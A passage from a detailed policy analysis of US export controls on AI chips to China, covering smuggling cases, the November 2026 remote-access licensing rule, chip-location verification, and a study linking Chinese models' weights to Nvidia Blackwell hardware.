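The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, not of what reached China. Prosecutors give a specific figure for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say about $510 million of servers went there. They also say the company was buying more servers than it could have stored or used, and that it diverted most of them, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of them as smuggled. At Epoch AI's ratio of compute to price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e, enough for seven copies of the illustrative pretraining run.

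The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that this customer provided a twentieth of Supermicro's income in those two years. A seller has good reason to check a customer that large, and prosecutors say that Supermicro did check but that the dummy servers fooled its staff. They also accuse Sun of lying to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China.

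On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea does not establish the $2.5 billion figure or the guilt of the others. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, and says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it has cut ties with all three men.

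### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure is the difference, about 50,000. Those GPUs may have gone to China, or some may have been in places or boxes that Nvidia did not see. Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look at all the boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list.

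Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, then by the rough calculation above, the diversion part of Epoch AI's estimate falls by about 30 percent, from 600,000 to 430,000 H100e.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Agents from BIS and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that June, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). But the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a license to receive US-controlled goods, until 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six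 Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred.

The listing followed weeks of public pressure. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had supported blacklisting Megaspeed for months, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In mid-November, Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted that nobody had accused Nvidia itself of illegal sales.

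Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's supply because Commerce left out a designation covering foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still cut Megaspeed off from them.

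A rule that took effect on 19 November may matter more. It requires exporters to get a license to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although US-based companies and their subsidiaries are exempt. Officials can therefore question a suspicious buyer before the sale instead of looking for the chips afterward.

### What BIS can enforce

More licenses mean more work for BIS, which is a small office. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had a budget of $191 million, and urged Congress to grant the $313 million the White House had requested. Its budget for export enforcement had shrunk after adjusting for inflation, even as BIS took on the controls on Russia and on AI chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year BIS spent on enforcement.

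CNAS argues that extra funding would pay for itself through fines, since several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties above $200 million. It also proposes that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owner, and that the government pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Paying whistleblowers would raise the share of smuggling detected, because a scheme that fools inspectors still needs employees and brokers who know about it.

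The Megaspeed case suggests that money isn't the only limit on enforcement. Investigators already had Nvidia's records and had visited Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department still took more than a year to add it to the Entity List. The department added no one to the list between October 2025 and November 2026.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, the remedy with the most support in Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The bill allows several methods, including site inspections, company declarations and a signal from the chip itself. The signal is the hardest to evade. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that the signal was also the cheapest method.

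A signal can prove roughly where a chip is because messages take time to travel. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers each way:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

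If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a chip can look closer only if someone extracts its key. This location check is therefore better at clearing honest owners than at finding smuggled chips. A chip that never connects sends no answer, and neither does one that hasn't been unpacked.

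Industry disagrees about whether this can work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Its chief executive said in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has told Reuters that the software can show which country a chip is in.

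The Senate's version of the annual defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not passed it by 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

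The bill might still produce a weak check. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. If Commerce chose inspections, they would only have to be "periodic", and an owner who knew the date could prepare. Commerce would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips exported or transferred after that. It would therefore not find the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China, although those will matter less as newer chips replace them.

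Even a good location check would only show officials that a chip has moved. They could not switch it off, and would still have to find out who moved it and stop the next sale. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a license to operate. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing. A chip that stays in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company rented it to train a model. Ansari estimates, from earlier work, that chips able to count their own operations for regulators would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

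## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Developers can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access over a network, which is called remote access. For example, engineers in Beijing can use chips in a Malaysian data center whose owner bought them legally. This appeared to be lawful for years, but on 19 November 2026 a new US rule began requiring licenses for the larger rentals.

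### Why the earlier controls missed rental

Export controls apply to goods that cross a border or change hands. When a cloud company rents out computing time, the chips stay in its building and the customer gets only the results. BIS used to treat computing capacity as outside the rules for this reason. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's old advice that "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology".

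In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a state under an arms embargo. The rule did not specify whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies acted as if it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The article attributes this mainly to data centers serving China, and probably also to smuggling. But American cloud companies also build data centers in the region, so import figures don't show who uses the chips.

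The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement.

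On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the same guidance let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore needed a license to buy an H100, but it could apparently rent one from a nearby data center without a license.

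Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to address the same gap, telling colleagues that China could "access our tech through the cloud", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill, but by mid-November it had been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months.

### Training in someone else's data center

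A Chinese developer needs a cloud company that can buy the servers, usually one with its headquarters outside the embargoed states. The developer then has to get its data to the servers. At about four bytes per token, the 30 trillion tokens of the illustrative pretraining run take up 120 terabytes, which fits on half a dozen large hard drives. The engineers can start and monitor the run from China, then copy the finished weights back. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the weights would be 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

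In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the company was renting about 2,400 chips. In 75 days at 35 percent utilization, those chips would supply about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Flash.

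ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has had access to far more, about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to press reports. If these are B200s, they equal about 82,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, wrote in November that Alibaba and ByteDance had used overseas data centers to train advanced models, according to HeadTopics' *Commerce Department closes AI chip remote access loophole*. She was pressing for tighter controls and may have relied on the same press reports, so her letter adds little independent evidence.

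In July 2026 the White House made an allegation about Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, and chips in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company was apparently trying to rent chips in Europe as well. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for Kimi K3 was 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, less than a tenth of the number reported for ByteDance, so a single mid-sized rental could have been enough. That makes the allegation plausible but doesn't prove it.

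The total amount of rented compute is much less certain than the amount smuggled. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves rentals out, and cloud companies rarely publish customer lists. ByteDance's reported chips would add only about 4 percent to the 1.86 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. That would shorten China's lag by less than two weeks, by the lag formula from the first section. If total rentals were ten times ByteDance's reported chips, they would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling and shorten the lag by about three months. The factor of ten is only a guess, used to show how much the effect on the lag depends on total rentals, which nobody has measured.

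Rented chips may also be more useful to a developer than their share of the total suggests. A developer can rent Blackwells that are already linked together in one building and come with Nvidia's software and an operator who replaces broken chips. Huawei's chips have struggled most with long training runs, which depend on this kind of networking, software and maintenance.

### What needs a license now

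BIS released the new rule on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some news reports gave the release date instead. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

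Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved and counts data centers together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

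An operator can also need a license for chips it already owns. If it starts renting them out above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. According to WilmerHale, this also applies to American cloud companies' data centers abroad.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS also counts compute used by a customer from an unrestricted country toward the threshold if the customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. A Singaporean startup that runs its own model in a Malaysian data center and sells access to a Chinese firm could fall into the last group. The rule could therefore restrict running agents for Chinese customers as well as training Chinese models.

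BIS relies on chip sellers to enforce the rule. They must get information from the data center about how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed state owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. This gives BIS some power over operators it can't easily inspect, because those that hide their customers will struggle to buy more chips. It has less power over operators that already have all the chips they want.

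Data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, or they face future export restrictions. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS did not define "significant" in this provision, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold.

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The data center must provide the compute only for the recommender system, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. BIS considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security, but the same GPUs can often train a language model. ByteDance depends on recommendations for TikTok, so it could have a legitimate reason to rent large numbers of chips under the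 exception. The data center operator would then have to notice if ByteDance started using the chips for something else.

The same rule requires a license for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use the chips. US companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports identify the parties, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity, according to a National Law Review (2026) summary of the rule. Exempt shipments are still subject to the data center rule. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless only preapproved companies are involved, according to Holland & Knight.

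BIS can add more countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia follows through, its records could make large rentals easier to find.

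### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the two differ in several ways:

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where chip shipments need a license | All, with easier terms for some | Those already restricted and five more, plus data centers anywhere abroad that exceed the threshold |
| Amount allowed without a license | 26.9 million TPP shipped per customer per year | 12 million TPP of access for restricted companies |
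| Weights of the strongest closed models | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Enforcement | Never enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The new allowance is less than half the old one, but the old one limited how many chips a customer could receive each year, while the new one limits how much computing capacity restricted companies can use, even on chips that arrived years ago.

The repeal also ended the Diffusion Rule's plan to attach security conditions to large chip clusters regardless of who used them. The restrictions on a data center now depend on whether its customers have ties to an embargoed state.

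### What 12 million TPP allows

By National Law Review's figures, a data center can provide up to 757 H100s, or 333 of the faster B200s, without a license. At 35 percent utilization, 757 H100s running for 75 days supply:

757 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (75 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the illustrative pretraining run. At 15 percent utilization, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, the figure would fall to about 7 × 10²³.

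The threshold limits how many chips a company uses at once, not how long it uses them. A patient developer could therefore finish a bigger run:

| Pretraining run | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s at 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 3.6 months |
| Illustrative model | 9 × 10²⁴ | About 13 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | About 14 months |

At its historical pace, frontier compute would double twice during a run of 13 or 14 months, so the resulting model would probably be out of date when it was finished. But a developer could still train a compact model like V4-Flash at a modest cost. Renting 757 chips for 75 days costs about $2 million to $4 million at the H800 prices that Denain and Wu give. A small Chinese developer could do a lot of work without needing a license.

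Running agents takes fewer chips than training them. At the rough estimate of ten agents per H100 used earlier for the illustrative model, 757 chips could run about 7,500 agents at once. The threshold ignores memory, as the October 2023 limits did, so a renter could choose H200s, whose faster memory would let them run more agents.

The companies in the reported cases would need licenses. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips come to about 108 times the licensing threshold if they are B200s. The 300 servers in the Wall Street Journal's story would come to about three times the threshold if they held 2,400 H100s.

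### Splitting the work between providers

A developer would need six unconnected providers to assemble 4,000 H100s without a license. This arrangement is poorly suited to pretraining because the delay between distant sites would slow every step. Connecting the sites might also make them count as linked. BIS counts digital links as well as physical ones, so a cloud system spread over several sites can still exceed the threshold, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

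But it is unclear how the rule applies when a customer connects the sites without telling their operators. Each provider might believe it was renting out 700 chips and know nothing about the other five providers. The license requirement depends on what a company knows, and the checks that BIS describes cover who the customers are and who owns them, but not obviously what they rent elsewhere.

RL is much easier to split, since chips at several providers could generate attempts and send the results to one cluster that updates the weights. The developer would have to send out new weights from time to time, which takes about 21 minutes for a model the size of V4-Pro over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Experiments are also easy to split, since a developer can run different ones in different places. Final training runs take only a small part of a developer's compute, so much of the rest might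 fit under several separate thresholds.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule is also unclear about whether BIS will add together the access of several restricted customers at one data center. If it does, ten Chinese customers could each use about 75 H100s without a license. Otherwise each could use 757, and a large developer would have an obvious reason to rent through apparently independent companies. The requirement to check indirect ownership is meant to prevent that, but shell companies have already fooled chip sellers who checked their customers.

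Another option is to rent chips inside the United States. The new rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from an American facility. However, US authorities can investigate an operator at home far more easily than one in Malaysia.

### Objections to the rule

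Nvidia first warned chip buyers about a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which it said could expose both them and Nvidia to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites CNBC. The worry is reasonable, since a server maker or cloud company could now face penalties over a customer it has never met. Supporters of the rule can reply that the risk gives companies a reason to check who rents the chips, because without it a seller does better by not asking.

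Nvidia has also begun requiring its partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official partner status. A large data center could meet the 51 percent condition and still exceed the threshold in the new BIS rule. For example, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which would be more than six times the threshold.

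Jensen Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei applies to rental too, but it is weak while Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. A better argument for allowing rental is that the supplier keeps the chips and can cut the customer off, which is impossible once someone has smuggled them into China. However, cutting off access does not undo the training, because the customer keeps the finished model and can run it in its own country on whatever chips it has.

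Lawyers also question whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and by treating a change of use as a transfer, it can claim to regulate the chips rather than the service. It also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited rentals where a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data center's compute, and it has urged companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the old advice on cloud computing.

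China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised unspecified measures in response.

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and its effect was not yet known. Existing operators had until February to get licenses, and BIS reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial. It could refuse the largest rentals or approve many of them, as it approved the direct sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China.

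## Which chips the leading Chinese models were trained on

Estimates of smuggled and rented chips don't show which companies used them, or what for. Developers sometimes say which hardware they used for a model. In November 2026 a small research group published a way to check these claims, using traces that the chip that generated a model's starting weights can leave in the trained weights.

### What developers have disclosed

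DeepSeek has said that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, and Moonshot AI has said the same of Kimi K2 and K2.5, according to Unemployment Labs. Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a license until late October 2023, when the US government applied new export limits to them ahead of schedule. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent used the H20, which also needed no license at the time, for its Hunyuan-Large model.

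Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) cites a job advertisement in which Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, "entirely on domestic chips". Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a language model, entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". ASICs are chips designed for one kind of work, and Meituan's phrase doesn't identify who made them.

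Most developers don't disclose which chips they trained their models on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers the 4,000 models most downloaded, as of early May 2026, from the company's website, where developers publish AI models. The auditors searched each model's page, code and papers for mentions of hardware. Zhipu was the only notable developer they found that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

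The disclosures are probably not representative. A Chinese company gains politically by announcing that it used Huawei chips and risks little by naming chips that Nvidia once sold legally, but it has good reason not to disclose that it used Blackwells.

### How weights reveal a chip

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published the group's study on 12 November 2026. Its method depends on the random-looking numbers that developers fill a network with before training. An algorithm usually generates these numbers from a single number called a seed. The algorithm in this case is Philox. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same numbers again.

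A GPU generates these numbers on many processor cores at once, and each core produces its own sequence. Where a number ends up in the weights therefore depends on how many cores share the work. In a simplified example, chips with three and four cores use the same seed to fill eight places (A2 is the second number from core A):

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
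| Three cores | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four cores | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows match in the first three places and then differ. Real chips have many more cores. The H100, H800 and H200 have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some almost intact. This can happen when a token never appears in the training text, so the weights that represent it get almost no corrections. DePue looked for these nearly unchanged values and tried to reproduce them.

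He didn't know the seeds, so he searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout. With that many attempts, some wrong combinations will resemble the weights by luck. Statisticians measure how far a result stands out from luck in sigma, or standard deviations. If chance matches follow a bell curve, about 6 in 10¹⁶ wrong combinations reach 8 sigma, so the search should produce very few of them:

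(6 × 10¹²) × (6 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 0.004

Unemployment Labs estimates that the strongest match produced by chance would be about 8 sigma, an estimate that looks cautious. Its weakest individual test reached 20 sigma, and the strongest evidence for each of the six models it linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Chance can't explain matches that strong, but a mistake in the method might.

DePue therefore tested the method on real chips. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 failed to reproduce them. A rented GB200 closely reproduced 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3. The match also failed when the researchers changed the number of cores or threads in the calculation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek,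 Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

The group also checked 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and its readings matched the developers' statements for all 24. A method that was wrong one time in eight would get all 24 right only about 4 percent of the time, so if these models are typical, the true error rate is probably lower than one in eight.

### Four companies that moved to Blackwell

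The six models that match Blackwell come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper:

| Developer | Last Hopper match before the change | Blackwell matches | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
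| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

The six models may come from only five pretraining runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be K3 with more post-training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, came out six weeks before K3. Most of its weights date from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, so Moonshot probably added that part on newer chips.

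The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. This doesn't show whether their developers complied with the controls, because the method can't distinguish an H800 bought legally in 2023 from a smuggled H100 or a licensed H200. For the same reason, the study can't confirm DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s rather than H100s.

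Unemployment Labs' estimates of roughly 500 to 3,000 chips per Blackwell run are much weaker evidence than the fingerprints, because the weights don't record how many chips a developer used. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* gives higher figures from the same study, about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 12,000 for the five runs together. The group revised its report on the day of publication, which may explain the difference. The group also said it was not confident in the estimates, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

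Even 12,000 Blackwells would equal only about 30,000 H100e, or 1.6 percent of China's compute at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If enforcement had stopped 95 percent of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, the remaining 33,000 H100e would still have exceeded the compute of all five clusters.

### Limits of the evidence

A fingerprint identifies the chip that generated a model's starting values, not necessarily the chips that trained it. Generating those values takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training, so a developer could do it on one Blackwell server and then train the model on other chips.

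Moving the whole run to other chips would be odd, since a training program normally generates the starting values on the cluster where it will run. The 24 test cases support the simpler explanation that a run stays on the chips where it began, because the fingerprint agreed with the hardware the developer had named in every case. But one of those cases also shows that developers mix chips. The fingerprint of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matches the GB200, which Nvidia names for only one phase of that model's training. DeepSeek or Moonshot could likewise have done part of the training on older or Chinese chips.

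A different chip could in principle produce the same pattern, but the only alternative DePue found was specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a license for export to China. He ruled it out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

Earlier allegations agree with the results for DeepSeek and Moonshot. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). In July 2026 the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, made an allegation against Moonshot that named the GB300, both in servers the company had obtained and in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The study, published four months later, matched Moonshot's Kimi K3 to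 the GB200 or GB300. Kratsios relied on US intelligence that outsiders can't inspect, so this agreement matters more than it would if he had cited public evidence.

None of this proves smuggling in a particular case, because the weights don't show where a chip was or who owned it. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the developers could have used chips in an offshore data center without necessarily breaking the law. No one has reported a US license for exporting these chips to China, so a direct sale is the least likely explanation.

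Independent checking has been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. In mid-November his public code covered only five sets of weights, leaving out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha. But anyone can download the weights and rent a B300, so a false result would be easy to expose.

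The Vanguard found no comment from the companies named in the study. When reports that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips first appeared, Nvidia told Bloomberg it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" they described, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

The method works only on open-weight models, and now that developers know about it, they can defeat it by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or an old Hopper chip. Fakti raises the possibility of using fingerprints to enforce the controls, but they may work mainly on models that developers have already published.

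### The GLM and LongCat claims

Zhipu's GLM language models appear to contradict the study. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) described GLM-5.2 as "powered by Huawei silicon". But the newest GLM model that DePue could read matches Hopper.

The conflict mostly disappears once training and inference are separated, because a company can train a model on Nvidia chips, serve every customer from Huawei chips and truthfully call the service domestic. When Zhipu later announced GLM-5.3-Flash, it claimed that more than 100,000 domestic chips serve the model to users, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu would not confirm which companies made the chips, though Chinese media named Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon as possible suppliers.

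Zhipu may also have done some training on domestic chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for training, except when post-training large models or training small ones such as GLM-Image, which has 16 billion parameters. A model that began on Hopper and went through RL on Ascend would still match Hopper, because its starting values came from a Hopper chip. The GLM model that DePue read may also be older than GLM-5.2, in which case his result doesn't bear on the Huawei claim about GLM-5.2.

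Domestic chips help with training even when developers use them only to serve customers. Serving takes many chips, so a developer that moves it to Huawei's chips can keep its Nvidia chips for pretraining. Zhipu's 100,000 domestic chips are 25 times the number of H100s that the illustrative pretraining run needs, although each is probably slower than an H100.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best candidate for a large language model trained without Nvidia chips. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in its published weights, which fits the company's account. But training might have erased a fingerprint, or Meituan might have generated the starting values some other way, so its absence is much weaker evidence than the matches for the six Blackwell models.

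### Progress with and without restricted chips

DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash depended at least partly on hardware that BIS has never generally allowed China to buy, unless their developers moved the work to other chips after the first step. This makes it much harder to use these models to argue, as critics of the controls often do, that Chinese developers caught up without the chips that the United States was withholding. DeepSeek-V3 is still a fair example if the company trained it on H800s bought before the controls covered them, but the evidence for that is DeepSeek's own account.

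The evidence does not show that the developers needed Blackwells. A company could complete the same run with about two and a half H100s in place of each Blackwell. Moonshot still used H800s for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Comparing a company's last model trained on Hopper chips with its first trained on Blackwells would not isolate the benefit of the new chips, because the developers also changed their data and training methods.

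The study is evidence against premise 2 of the safety argument, that the United States can deny chips to the states it chooses. It also removes some of the best evidence against premise 3, that a state without the chips can't get the capability another way. If the strongest Chinese models used restricted chips, they can't show what China would have achieved without them. Mahadik (2026) notes in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that dependence on these chips could challenge the view that China is catching up.

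If the November rule and tighter enforcement cut these companies off from Blackwell chips, their next models will be a better test of how much they mattered.

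## Training strong models with less compute

A developer that cannot get enough chips can try to train with fewer. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it said was trained on 2,048 H800 chips. In the company's own tests, V3 roughly matched leading American chat models of the time. DeepSeek published its methods, and other Chinese developers built on them. Methods like these clearly reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, but it is much less certain that they close the gap with developers who have plenty of chips.

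### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

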